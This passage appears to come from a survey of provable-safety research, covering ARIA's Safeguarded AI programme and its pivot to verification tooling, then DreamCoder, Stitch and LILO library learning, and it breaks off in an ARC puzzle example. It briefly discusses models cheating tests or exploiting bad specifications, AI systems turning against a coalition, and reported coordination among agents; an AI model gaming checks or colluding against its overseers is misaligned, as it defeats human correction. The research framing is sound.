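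A third team, SAILS, works on supply chains for medicines. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for a gatekeeper. It is now working with industrial partners. The interviews help show what customers need, but only a working controller could show whether a gatekeeper outperforms existing methods.

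### Why ARIA dropped the machine-learning phase

ARIA had set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the AI models in the workflow. The first phase funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and its chief executive quickly agreed.

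Dalrymple gave his reasons in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and METR's measurements showed the same pattern. He therefore expected many of the workflow's AI capabilities to "come online soon by default", which made a team dedicated to developing them seem much less valuable. ARIA would instead use the money to extend the verification tools.

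He also hoped that AI companies would train their models on these tools. A model trained to pass tests may learn to cheat. Cheating a proof checker is much harder, although a model could still exploit a bad specification. This training would also make models better at using the tools, which would make the tools more useful.

Later results support his forecast for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Both companies developed these abilities without ARIA's £18 million. But the cancelled phase was also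 supposed to produce verifiable controllers for physical systems such as power grids, and proofs about software provide little evidence that those will appear by default.

The pivot suggests that a small specialised project cannot keep pace with frontier AI. A specialised AI model loses value whenever the general models it competes with improve, while a modelling language or proof checker becomes more valuable because better models can write more proofs with it. A programme with a small budget is therefore better off developing tools that frontier models can use than developing a rival to them. Cheaper verification also reduces the alignment tax for any developer who wants a proof. However, the cancelled machine-learning phase was supposed to test whether a certified controller could outperform uncertified ones, so the pivot leaves open whether provably safe systems can compete with unsafe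 ones.

### The second thesis and the turn to cybersecurity

In 2026 Ammann, who had been the programme's technical specialist from the beginning, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million into tooling. She wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme had originally planned to prevent dangerous AI systems from acting without a gatekeeper. It now assumes that some will do so, and tries to make their likely targets harder to attack.

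For similar reasons, ARIA cancelled the second phase of its physical applications, although existing projects could finish. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than offering a general-purpose chat model to anyone. The plan depended on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, and ARIA now considers that assumption false.

The first target is cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals dated 20 May, argues that defenders should have the advantage. Someone who attacks over a network can only send bits to a program, and the attack works only if the program behaves in a way its designers didn't intend. If engineers specify the acceptable behaviour and prove that the program never departs from it, the attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026)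 contrasts this with finding and repairing bugs one at a time. AI helps attackers and defenders about equally in finding bugs, but defenders also have to install each repair without interrupting the systems people rely on.

Earlier projects such as the seL4 operating-system kernel and the American HACMS programme showed that such software can be built, but building it took years of expert labour. ARIA expects AI to reduce that labour. The call cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications. Standard AI models had to write a program and a proof for each one, and they succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean.

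ARIA's argument does not cover attacks that rely on deceived employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical measurements of a device. In the call, ARIA estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Perfect proofs would therefore leave more than half of the cost unaffected, though defenders could then concentrate on the remaining attacks.

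The call offers £20 million in total. Between three and six "blue teams" will each receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build and verify software, and one independent "red team" will receive £2 million to £3 million to attack it. Work proceeds in eight-week cycles. The blue teams spend six weeks building and proving a component, the red team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. ARIA planned to start the first projects on 1 September 2026 and finish all projects by the end of November 2027, which leaves time for about eight cycles. It expects a team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or up to about £1.6 million over eight cycles, which is roughly half of a typical grant. Much of that will presumably pay for running AI models that other organisations have trained.

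If the red team breaks a component whose proof is valid, the cause must be an incomplete specification, a kind of attack the proof did not cover or a false assumption about the computer. These gaps between a model and the world are the main weakness of proofs, and critics of GS AI have emphasised them. The red team's attacks should provide evidence about how often they matter, at least for software. By December 2026 ARIA was accepting further blue-team proposals on a rolling basis, with quarterly reviews, and said it would announce successful applicants in the coming months.

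### A toolkit for fleets of AI agents

The planned toolkit starts with a common modelling language. Like the language the OAA required, it would combine different kinds of mathematics and represent both probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. A model of a power grid, for example, could include voltages that change continuously, switches that jump between states, equipment that fails at random, and software. The language's designers rely on category theory, which studies how mathematical structures fit together. Ammann compares their ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the basis of SQL databases.

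Combining models matters because a danger may originate in one system and cause harm in another. Dalrymple's example is an epidemic lockdown that changes the demand for electricity. Grid modellers might prove that the probability of a blackout is at most 1 per cent as long as demand stays below 50 gigawatts, while epidemic modellers might prove that demand has at least a 99.5 per cent chance of staying below that limit. The total probability of a blackout is then at most 1.5 per cent, which is the 1 per cent risk when demand is below the limit plus the 0.5 per cent chance that it isn't. This method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, lets each group check its own part without understanding all of the other's.

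Dalrymple has pointed out that such a model doesn't have to predict everything. Nobody can forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but a good enough model might still support a proof that the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1 per cent. He says the proof could be too long for people to understand and could use neural networks, provided it bounds their errors and relies only on scientific assumptions that people can read.

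A database would store these models together with their specifications and proofs. Existing proof software is designed for a few people editing text files, whereas Ammann wants thousands of AI agents to work on the same proof at once. Each agent would have its own copy and share its changes later. Suppose one agent raises a pump's maximum flow from 10 to 12 litres per second, while another proves that a tank cannot overflow if the flow never exceeds 10. An ordinary version-control system might combine the two files without detecting the conflict. The planned database would reject the combination and identify the violated condition, because it would check proofs whenever an agent saves a change, rechecking only what the change affects. Programmers have begun to write such a system, called Kolm, which is supposed to exchange proofs with Lean. In mid-2026 Dalrymple described it as very early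 work and expected useful modelling tools at the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish.

Ammann wants interfaces that help people review specifications by showing them unusual cases and hidden assumptions. In the earlier grid example, such an interface might show the operators the controller that reduces days with injuries from 50 to 2, and prompt them to confirm that they want to reject it. Other researchers are studying how the people affected by a system should agree on acceptable risks, and how a company could prove a claim about its software without revealing confidential details.

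She hopes these methods will let a small group of people supervise a much larger fleet of agents. An important uncertainty she lists is that the amount of useful work people can get from the agents still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, even though the approach doesn't require blind trust in AI. A proof checker that rejects bad proofs still can't make an uncooperative AI system find good ones.

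### Neural certificates

When a neural network controls a system, a direct proof of safety may be too hard to find. Ammann instead proposes a neural certificate, a learned function whose existence implies that the system has the desired property.

Suppose that a machine is *x* whole degrees above its target temperature. Each minute it cools by one degree with a probability of 90 per cent and warms by one degree with a probability of 10 per cent. It starts at *x* = 1, stops safely at 0 and breaks at 4. It could move up and down for any length of time, so nobody can list every possible history. The certificate instead assigns the number V(*x*) = 9<sup>*x*</sup> to each temperature:

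| *x* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(*x*) | 1 | 9 | 81 | 729 | 6,561 |

At *x* = 2, the expected value of V one minute later is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 729 = 81, equal to its present value. The same is true at 1 and 3. The expected value therefore never rises above its starting value of 9. If the machine breaks with probability *q*, the expected value must eventually be at least 6,561*q*. So 6,561*q* ≤ 9, and *q* is at most about 0.14 per cent. The exact probability is 0.12 per cent, slightly below the bound.

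A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises. A related kind of certificate, the Lyapunov function, decreases as a system approaches its target, which proves that the system settles there. In the example, checking the certificate took three short calculations, but finding the formula 9<sup>*x*</sup> required insight. Nobody could guess a suitable formula for a power grid with thousands of variables, so an AI system trains a neural network to serve as V. It adjusts the network until the conditions hold in a sample of states. A verifier then searches for other states in which they fail, and the AI system adds any it finds to the training data and retrains the network.

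Ammann expects certificates to be far easier to check than to find. This is clearly true when there are only three states. In a system that changes continuously, however, the verifier has to bound the certificate network over whole regions of states, and usually has to analyse the controller too, since it determines what happens next. Both tasks face the loose bounds and exponential growth that make other neural networks hard to verify. A certificate reduces a claim about the unlimited future to a claim about a single step, but for a large controller even that step may be too hard to check.

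### Dalrymple's change of view

By mid-2026 Dalrymple had abandoned the political premise of his original plan. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the method was still technically feasible but would arrive too late. In 2022 he had expected the OAA to take 5 to 10 years, until 2027 to 2032, but he now thinks it would need to be ready already.

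He also argues that coordinated restraint is no longer viable. China has a large project to end its dependence on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. Even if the project eventually fails, the prospect of success gives China's leaders less reason to accept a slowdown. He thinks some governments and companies would now rather race than have everyone slow down. He concedes that a disaster could change this. He also still considers a narrower agreement feasible, in which the United States and China would allow only vetted organisations to use the most capable models, because both countries could accept that and continue to compete.

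Dalrymple also estimated how much work a confined superintelligence could do if it had to prove, as Ammann requires, that each solution was the only correct one. Ammann had left that question open. To ensure that a protective mask has only one best design, for example, developers would specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape. Dalrymple guesses that tasks that people could specify this way generate 5 to 12 per cent of GDP, or £150 billion to £360 billion a year in a £3 trillion economy.

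He doesn't explain how he got these figures, and the proofs of uniqueness might be impractical for many of the tasks. Even so, the estimate shows how large the alignment tax could be. A country that used superintelligent AI only in this way would leave 88 to 95 per cent of its economy without it, while a less careful rival could use it everywhere. If AI were equally valuable in every part of the economy, most of the estimated range would exceed the 5 per cent in Dalrymple's original condition for an agreement, but not by much. Weaker forms of assurance could cover more work, but at higher risk.

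Dalrymple has become much more optimistic, despite giving up on coordination. He puts the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI at "less than five percent", according to the podcast's notes. Its introduction, which an AI model wrote, gives his 2022 estimate as above 70 per cent. He bases part of his case on published research in which language models trained to write insecure code also began to praise Hitler. This suggests that different kinds of bad behaviour are connected inside a model. He infers that good behaviour is connected in the same way, so training a model in one virtue should strengthen others. He adds that customers avoid deceptive products, which gives companies a commercial reason to make their models behave well. The experiments are stronger evidence for the connection between bad behaviours than for the one between good behaviours, and customers can avoid only the deception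 they notice.

His confidence also rests on his own conversations with language models. He has questioned each new generation for years, and says that in 2025 some began to seem wise to him. The notes quote him as calling this evidence so empirical that he "can't even transfer the evidence", and he encourages people to have such conversations themselves. But a model that had merely learned which answers thoughtful people approve of would make the same impression, a possibility acknowledged in the AI-written introduction. These conversations therefore give readers little reason to adopt his 5 per cent.

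Dalrymple still expects some AI systems to act against people, and hopes that a coalition of well-behaved ones will contain them. The programme's tools would help the coalition's members prove to one another that their software is reliable. He gives the example of 20 AI systems working together, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against the group's purpose on a given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that a majority fail on the same day is less than 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. If all 20 always fail together, the chance is 1 in 1,000 each day, or about 31 per cent over a year. He thinks different standing instructions would probably make the systems diverse enough, though he would prefer different models as well. The coordination among OpenAI's agents that METR reported in August 2026 is a reason to demand stronger evidence that the systems would fail independently before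 relying on such a coalition.

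## DreamCoder and learning a library of programs

Inductive program synthesis produces programs that people can read, whereas a gatekeeper checks the output of an opaque AI system. The search for these programs becomes impractical as they get longer. Engineers have usually kept it manageable by designing a small language for each kind of task, as in Microsoft Excel, which uses this method to work out text edits from examples. DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) builds much of the language itself. It solves easy tasks first, extracts useful functions from its solutions and adds them to a library, which it then uses to write programs for harder tasks. Researchers call this library learning.

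### Why a library makes the search shorter

Suppose a language has 10 functions and a task needs a program of 12 calls. If any function can follow any other, there are 10<sup>12</sup> such programs, and a computer that tests 1,000 a second would take about 32 years to try them all. Now suppose that solving earlier tasks has produced five more functions, each replacing several calls, so that the same program needs only 4 calls. With 15 functions, there are 15<sup>4</sup>, or about 50,000, programs of this length, and the computer can test them all in less than a minute.

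The number of candidates is roughly the number of choices at each step raised to the power of the program's length. A library makes programs shorter but adds choices at each step. If the five new functions had been useless for this task, the program would still have needed 12 calls, and there would have been 130 times as many candidates as before. A library therefore has to contain functions that many tasks can use.

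DreamCoder also trains a neural network to reduce the number of choices. If the network narrowed the 15 functions to 4 plausible ones at each step, only 4<sup>4</sup>, or 256, candidates would remain.

### The objective

DreamCoder treats choosing the library and writing the programs as one problem in probability. Ellis and colleagues define the joint probability of a library and a set of tasks as

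J(D, θ) = P(D, θ) × ∏<sub>x ∈ X</sub> Σ<sub>ρ</sub> P(x | ρ) P(ρ | D, θ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- X is the set of tasks, and x is one of them.
- ρ is a program. The sum covers every possible program.
- D is the library, including the functions DreamCoder starts with.
- θ is a list of weights that determine how often programs use each function in the library.
- P(D, θ) is the prior probability of the library and its weights. It is higher when the library's functions are short.
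- P(ρ | D, θ) is the probability of obtaining ρ by writing a program at random with this library and these weights. It is higher for short programs.
- P(x | ρ) measures how well the program fits the task. For most tasks it is 1 if the program gives the right output for every example and 0 otherwise. If the program itself involves chance, it is the probability that the program generates the observed examples.

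J is therefore high when the library is small and can be used to write a short, correct program for every task. The best library D\* maximises the integral of J over all values of θ, and the best weights θ\* then maximise J for that library.

The same objective can be expressed as compression, because the negative logarithm of a probability is a length in bits. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), which applies the method to descriptions of events, uses the simplest form:

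total length = L(D) + Σ<sub>x</sub> L(ρ<sub>x</sub> | D),

where L(D) is the length of the library and L(ρ<sub>x</sub> | D) is the length of the program for task x when written with that library. In the example above, each choice among 10 equally likely functions takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so the 12-call program takes about 40 bits. Each choice among 15 functions takes 3.9 bits, so the 4-call version takes about 16. If it takes 100 bits to define the five new functions, they are worth adding once they shorten at least five programs by this much.

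DreamCoder can't sum over infinitely many programs, so it keeps at most five for each task. Omitting the others can only make the sum smaller, so the result is a lower bound on J. DreamCoder raises this bound by repeating one wake phase and two sleep phases, named after the wake-sleep algorithm, an older method of training neural networks.

### Wake, abstraction and dreaming

In the wake phase, DreamCoder searches for programs while the library and the network stay fixed. It draws a random batch of tasks, and the network takes the examples for each one as input. The network's output, Q(ρ | x), estimates which programs are likely to solve task x. In practice it is a table that gives the probability of each function, given the function that calls it and the argument position. For instance, the table can allow the number 1 as the first argument of a division but not as the second, since dividing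 by 1 changes nothing. Until time runs out, DreamCoder generates programs from the most to the least probable and runs each on the examples. It keeps the five correct programs with the highest P(x | ρ) P(ρ | D, θ).

The abstraction phase extends the library. This is difficult mainly because programs can share a pattern without containing the same code. Suppose DreamCoder has solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting 1 from every number. Both programs work through the list one element at a time, but one contains "first + first" where the other contains "first − 1". Their shared pattern is the function `map`, which applies a function *f* to every element. To find it, DreamCoder has to rewrite "first + first" as *f*(first), where *f*(z) = z + z, even though no such *f* appears in the original program.

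Running a function means replacing the call with the function's body and filling in the arguments. DreamCoder reverses this step. For example, it can rewrite 5 + 5 as a call, with the argument 5, to a function that computes x + x, x + 5 or 5 + x, or to one that always computes 5 + 5. Every program has infinitely many such rewritings, so DreamCoder normally reverses at most three steps. Each of the two list programs still has about 10<sup>14</sup> rewritings, which would take centuries to enumerate. DreamCoder stores them in a graph where different rewritings share their common parts. The graph has about a million nodes and can be built in minutes.

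DreamCoder then gives each candidate library the score

log P(D) + max<sub>θ</sub> [ Σ<sub>x</sub> log Σ<sub>ρ ∈ B<sub>x</sub></sub> P(x | ρ) max<sub>ρ′</sub> P(ρ′ | D, θ) + log P(θ | D) − |θ|₀ ].

Here B<sub>x</sub> is the set of up to five programs kept for task x, ρ′ is any permitted rewriting of ρ, and |θ|₀ is the number of weights. The first term penalises long functions, because P(D) is proportional to exp(−λ × the total size of the library), where the designers choose λ. The last term penalises additional functions, since each requires another weight. It replaces an integral over θ that would be too hard to compute. DreamCoder repeatedly adds the function that raises the score most, until no function raises it.

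The dreaming phase trains the network. DreamCoder typically has only 100 to 200 tasks, far too few to train a large network, so half of the training data comes from tasks it has already solved and half from tasks it invents. To invent a task, it writes a random program with the current library and runs it to obtain inputs and outputs. The invented tasks improve as the library does. In a drawing domain, DreamCoder's early random programs mostly drew single line segments, but after 20 cycles they drew elaborate patterns.

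For each invented task, DreamCoder searches for the most probable program that solves it and trains the network to predict that program, rather than the random one that produced the task. If the random program reverses a list twice, for example, the network is trained to predict a program that just returns the list. This teaches the network to favour one way of writing equivalent programs, such as 1 + (1 + 1) and (1 + 1) + 1. In one test with sums, the trained network grouped additions in the same direction 98 per cent of the time and generated programs that added zero 2.5 per cent of the time. With a more conventional design and training method, these figures were 63 and 37 per cent.

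### From filtering a list to sorting it

An earlier version of the paper, *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), describes how the system learned to sort numbers. It first learned `filter`, which keeps only the elements that pass a test. It used `filter` to find the largest element of a list, then used both functions to find the *n*th largest, and finally used that to sort. A simplified version of these functions looks like this:

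```
filter(xs, test)   = the elements of xs that pass the test
maximum(xs)        = the x in xs for which filter(xs, "greater than x") is empty
nth_largest(xs, n) = maximum(filter(xs, "at least n - 1 elements of xs are greater"))
sort(xs)           = [nth_largest(xs, 1), nth_largest(xs, 2), ...]
```

For the list [3, 9, 5], every element passes the test for n = 1, and the largest is 9. For n = 2, only 3 and 5 pass, because each has at least one greater element, and the larger is 5. For n = 3, only 3 passes, so the result is [9, 5, 3].

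After six cycles, DreamCoder needed less than 10 minutes to find a sorting program with five calls to functions in its library. The same program written with only the starting functions has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find it. They describe the long version as cryptic, whereas the short one reads almost like a description of the method.

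### What DreamCoder solved

The researchers tested DreamCoder on eight kinds of task. Each task gave it very little information, typically 5 to 15 examples or a single image.

| Domain | Tasks | What the programs do |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 218, half for training | Transform lists of numbers |
| Text editing | 128 for training, 108 for testing | Turn "Alan Turing" into "A.T." |
| Drawing | 160, half for training | Move a pen to reproduce an image |
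| Block towers | 107, half for training | Move a simulated hand to build a tower |
| Text patterns | 256, half for training | Generate strings such as prices or phone numbers |
| Curves | Polynomials and rational functions | Fit a formula to numerical data |
| Physics | 60 laws and identities | Calculate quantities such as forces |
| Basic programming | 20 | Perform simple operations on lists |

In the first six domains, DreamCoder solved at least as many test problems as the best alternative. The gap was widest for drawings and towers, where it solved nearly all the problems. Versions without either the library or the network never solved more than 60 per cent. One alternative simply generated programs for 24 hours per task, producing up to 400 million. Others stored complete solutions in the library without looking for shared parts. DreamCoder took an average of 54 seconds to solve a test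 problem, and half took no more than 15 seconds.

Before training, DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent of the text-editing test problems within 10 minutes each. After training, it solved 79.6 per cent. The problems came from a 2017 competition whose best entrant had solved 82.4 per cent with an hour and eight processors per problem. Under those conditions, DreamCoder solved 84.3 per cent. The competition supplied a different hand-made set of functions for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them.

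In the physics experiment, DreamCoder started with arithmetic and general functions for lists, but no vectors or forces. It first learned operations on vectors, and then a general inverse-square law that it used for both gravitation and electrostatic force. Over five runs it solved an average of 84.3 per cent of the tasks, and 93.3 per cent in the best run. Its predecessor, EC<sup>2</sup>, averaged 81.1 per cent, so the newer methods made only a modest difference here. The data came from equations on revision sheets for school and medical-school exams. The experiment shows that DreamCoder can build useful concepts from simple ones, but not that it can discover unknown laws in real measurements.

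In the final experiment, DreamCoder started with a few operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and a way to write functions that call themselves. It solved all 20 tasks and built a library of 11 functions, including `map`. EC<sup>2</sup> built a larger library of less general functions and failed the harder tasks.

Training for one of the ordinary domains usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. The Lisp experiment took about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time, to learn functions that are standard material in programming courses. Ellis and colleagues conclude that learning so much from so little initial knowledge is unlikely to be the best route to AI, and they recommend giving such systems more to start with.

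### What limits its scale

DreamCoder still relies on people to choose a good starting language and suitable tasks. For drawing, the starting language had loops, a pen, and arithmetic on angles and distances. Some tasks must be easy enough to solve with the starting language, and the hard tasks must need similar functions to the easy ones. Ellis and colleagues point out that easy tasks about lists would not prepare DreamCoder for hard ones about graphs. DreamCoder learns new functions but not new data types or ways to organise a large program, and the paper calls the full problem of building a language automatically a major open challenge.

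The domains also have exact solutions. A list program's output is either right or wrong, and a program that draws a hexagon can match the target image exactly. Some text patterns contained exceptions and some formulas required the system to estimate numbers, but most real data are much messier. Ellis and colleagues expect programs that handle such data to rely more on probability and neural networks, which would make them less readable. Researchers have since tried program synthesis on the ARC visual puzzles and on world models written as code.

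A library delays the growth of the search but does not stop it. In the invented example, a task that needs 8 calls to the 15 functions has 2.6 billion candidates instead of 50,000, which the computer would need a month to test.

The computation needed to rewrite programs grows even faster. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, measured it on a set of list programs from which DreamCoder could learn five general functions, including `map` and `filter`. With one reversed step, DreamCoder found two of them in 67 seconds. With three steps, it found three in 38 minutes. With four, it found all five, but took more than two and a half days. When they gave DreamCoder 250 longer programs, it found no functions, even with several hours and 256 gigabytes of memory.

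### Stitch

Bowers and colleagues designed Stitch, a faster method for the abstraction phase. Given a collection of programs, Stitch finds the function that would shorten them most, but it does not solve tasks itself. It builds candidate functions piece by piece and checks where each one matches, instead of rewriting the programs to reveal a shared pattern.

The Stitch paper's example uses three small programs containing 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + x) and 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1)). Stitch might begin with the incomplete function "3 + ?", which matches in four places, including the inner 3 + x of the second expression. If it fills the gap with α × β, where α and β are arguments, three matches remain. Filling a gap can remove matches but never add any.

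This gives Stitch an upper limit on how many symbols any completed version can save. Replacing an expression cannot save more symbols than the expression contains. The four matching expressions contain 7, 7, 3 and 7 symbols, so no function beginning with "3 + " can save more than 24. If Stitch has already found a function in a larger collection that saves more than the limit, it can discard the whole family without examining its members. This is the branch-and-bound method that Dalrymple wanted for his verified simulator, and here too it never discards the best answer.

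On programs from five of DreamCoder's domains, Stitch took tens of milliseconds to find a function. It was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method and used about a hundredth of the memory, although DreamCoder had eight processors and Stitch had one. Stitch's libraries shortened programs about as well as DreamCoder's, and often better.

Stitch also handled the collections on which DreamCoder had failed. Each of the eight collections contained 250 programs for technical drawings or block buildings, and the average program length ranged from 76 to 189 symbols, depending on the collection. In repeated tests, Stitch learned up to 10 functions from 80 per cent of the programs, and the researchers measured how much those functions shortened the rest. For drawings of nuts and bolts, the remaining programs became 11.6 times shorter, and learning took a quarter of a second. For castles,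 they became 2.6 times shorter, and learning took 77 seconds. Without its methods for discarding candidates, Stitch could not finish any collection within limits of 90 minutes and 50 gigabytes of memory.

In exchange for its speed, Stitch recognises only patterns that programs share in their written form. It doesn't account for 7 × 2 being equal to 2 × 7, so it can miss that both double a number. It also cannot learn some general functions such as `map` when the shared pattern is hidden. A slower prototype first reverses one step, as DreamCoder does, and then applies Stitch's search. It found all five general functions in 51 minutes, less than 2 per cent of the time DreamCoder needed. Even so, Bowers and colleagues acknowledge a clear gap between these collections and real software.

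### LILO and language models

After abstraction became faster, the wake phase still took a lot of computation. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) puts DreamCoder's total processor time at more than two months per domain and notes that DreamCoder spends much of this finding ideas that programmers already know. The LILO system uses a language model to write programs from a description of the task and examples of earlier solutions. It then runs a DreamCoder-style search, extracts functions with Stitch, and uses a language model to name and briefly explain each one.

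Text editing illustrates the benefit. Many tasks involve vowels, which a program can represent as "a or e or i or o or u". A search without knowledge of language would have to consider 26<sup>5</sup>, or about 12 million, combinations of five letters, whereas a language model writes the correct one directly. Stitch finds this expression in several solutions and makes it a function called `fn_42`, which the language model renames `vowel_regex`.

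The researchers compared several versions of DreamCoder on editing strings, answering questions about scenes and drawing. The table shows the average percentage of test tasks solved in three runs.

| Method | Strings | Scenes | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder with task descriptions | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model alone | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and DreamCoder-style search | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
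| Language model and unnamed library | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model and named library | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| LILO (model, search and named library) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

LILO had the highest average in every domain, but the language model with search and no library did almost as well on strings and scenes, so the library accounts for little of LILO's lead there. LILO's lead on drawings was much larger, at 11 points, but its standard deviation there was 22 points, so three runs are weak evidence. Without the additional search, adding a library did not improve the model's results in any domain. Descriptive names for the functions helped with strings and scenes, because the model had used functions with meaningless names poorly.

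A second experiment provides better evidence that the libraries contain useful knowledge. Grand and colleagues removed the language model and ran an ordinary search with each finished library. The search solved 0.9 per cent of the drawing tasks with only the starting language, 30.6 per cent with DreamCoder's library and 41.1 per cent with LILO's. For the string tasks, the figures were 22.0, 41.6 and 64.3 per cent. A developer could therefore use a language model to build a library and then solve new tasks without it.

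LILO was also cheaper than DreamCoder. Grand and colleagues estimated that one round of writing programs with the language model cost as much as 48 processor-hours of DreamCoder's search. They used OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. Current models could probably solve many more of these tasks without a library.

### Successors and the question of reuse

A library is useful only if later programs call its functions. DreamCoder and Stitch make this likely because they add a function only if it shortens existing programs, and they reject functions that are useful for only one task. Systems that let a language model decide what to store lack this safeguard. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined LEGO-Prover and TroVE, two systems for mathematics that were reported to do better by learning a library, and found that they almost never reused a stored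 function. Further experiments suggested that most of the improvement came from letting the model correct its mistakes and from comparing several of its answers.

The same researchers returned to LEGO-Prover in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025). This time they found no evidence that it directly reused the lemmas, or small theorems, that it had stored. They also found evidence that it did not adapt them for new proofs. They recommend comparing library-learning systems with their rivals using the same amount of computing. Unused libraries are also a problem for readability, because they give a misleading impression of how a system solves problems.

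Newer work has focused on building libraries from code that language models have already written. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents Librarian, which generates several possible libraries for a group of programs and selects the best. It compressed the programs 1.6 to 2 times better than coding agents did, and more of its results worked correctly. This brings library learning closer to ordinary software, where AI agents can produce many separate solutions faster than people can organise them.

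*Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) addresses a theoretical weakness in DreamCoder. DreamCoder first finds solutions and then looks for a library that shortens them, but a different set of solutions might have led to a better library. The paper instead looks directly for a language in which every task has some suitable solution. It proves that versions of this problem are decidable, although an algorithm that decides them might be too slow to use.

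*DreamProver* (2026) applies the wake-sleep cycle to proofs. In the wake phase, it uses a language model to divide a theorem into smaller goals and prove them with lemmas from its library. In the sleep phase, it groups similar goals, generalises them into new lemmas and keeps those that are useful and pass verification. Unlike an ordinary function in DreamCoder's library, each lemma comes with a proof.

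### How far readable programs can be trusted

The safety argument for DreamCoder is that people can inspect what it has learned. The neural network that guides its search is as opaque as any other, but the finished program runs without it. DreamCoder also tests every suggestion on the examples, so a bad one usually wastes only computing time. This resembles using an untrusted AI system to find proofs, but the check is much weaker, since 15 examples show only what a program does on those 15 inputs. If several programs fit the examples, the network influences which one DreamCoder finds first, and could lead it to one that fails on other inputs.

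A reader can sometimes notice such a failure. Given a few example times such as "-00:16:05.9", DreamCoder learned a pattern that also generated "-00:93:53.2", even though minutes only go up to 59. A person who saw that the pattern allowed any digits could correct it directly.

Programs become harder to read as the library grows. The sorting program has only five calls, but to be sure what it does, a reader also has to understand `nth_largest`, `maximum` and `filter`. An error in `filter` would affect all the others. DreamCoder doesn't give its functions meaningful names, and Grand and colleagues say that understanding them requires knowing both the domain and lambda calculus, the mathematical notation DreamCoder writes them in. Ellis and colleagues found functions for polygons and circles in the drawing library, but also less obvious ones that they could describe only by their shapes, such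 as "s-curve". The function that saves the most symbols may not correspond to any idea that people have, so a shorter program isn't necessarily clearer.

LILO's names and explanations make a library easier to read but can also mislead. In one case the language model wrote that a drawing function doubled the length of each side, when the length was constant. A hurried reviewer might read such an explanation instead of the code, even though it comes from an unverified model. Testing or proving each claim in the explanation could catch these errors.

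A proof of safety requires a separate specification. For sorting, the specification might require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input, from largest to smallest. The simplified code shown earlier fails this specification. Given [9, 5, 5], it finds 9 and then 5, but it cannot find a third number because no number in the list has two greater than it. The code works on any list without repeated numbers, so examples without repeats would not reveal the error, but an attempt to prove that the code meets the specification would.

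Libraries could make such proofs easier. Once someone has proved that `filter` never adds an element or changes the order, a proof about `maximum` can use that result without re-examining the code of `filter`. But library-learning systems for code don't usually supply these theorems. *VeriBase* (2026) makes this point about DreamCoder, Stitch and LILO, and proposes to build libraries of theorems for software verification automatically. DreamCoder also chooses functions that shorten programs, which may not be the ones whose properties are easiest to state or prove.

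All of this concerns programs whose correct output people can define. DreamCoder can reproduce a picture of a block tower because it can run its program and compare the result with the target. A program that controls a car would also have to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, and no exact comparison can check whether it has. Developers would probably use a neural network for that part, so the code would depend on a component that nobody can read.

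## Program synthesis and neural networks on the ARC puzzles

François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 as a collection of visual puzzles in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver cannot rely on extensive practice at the same task. In the early years, program search did better than neural networks. Networks have since overtaken it, but some now write programs while solving the puzzles, which makes the two approaches harder to compare.

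### A puzzle and two ways to solve it

A puzzle consists of pairs of grids with at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. There are typically two to six demonstrations, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). In the invented example below, digits stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
Demonstration 1        Demonstration 2        Test
0 3 0     0 0 0        5 0 0     0 0 0        4 0 2     ? ? ?
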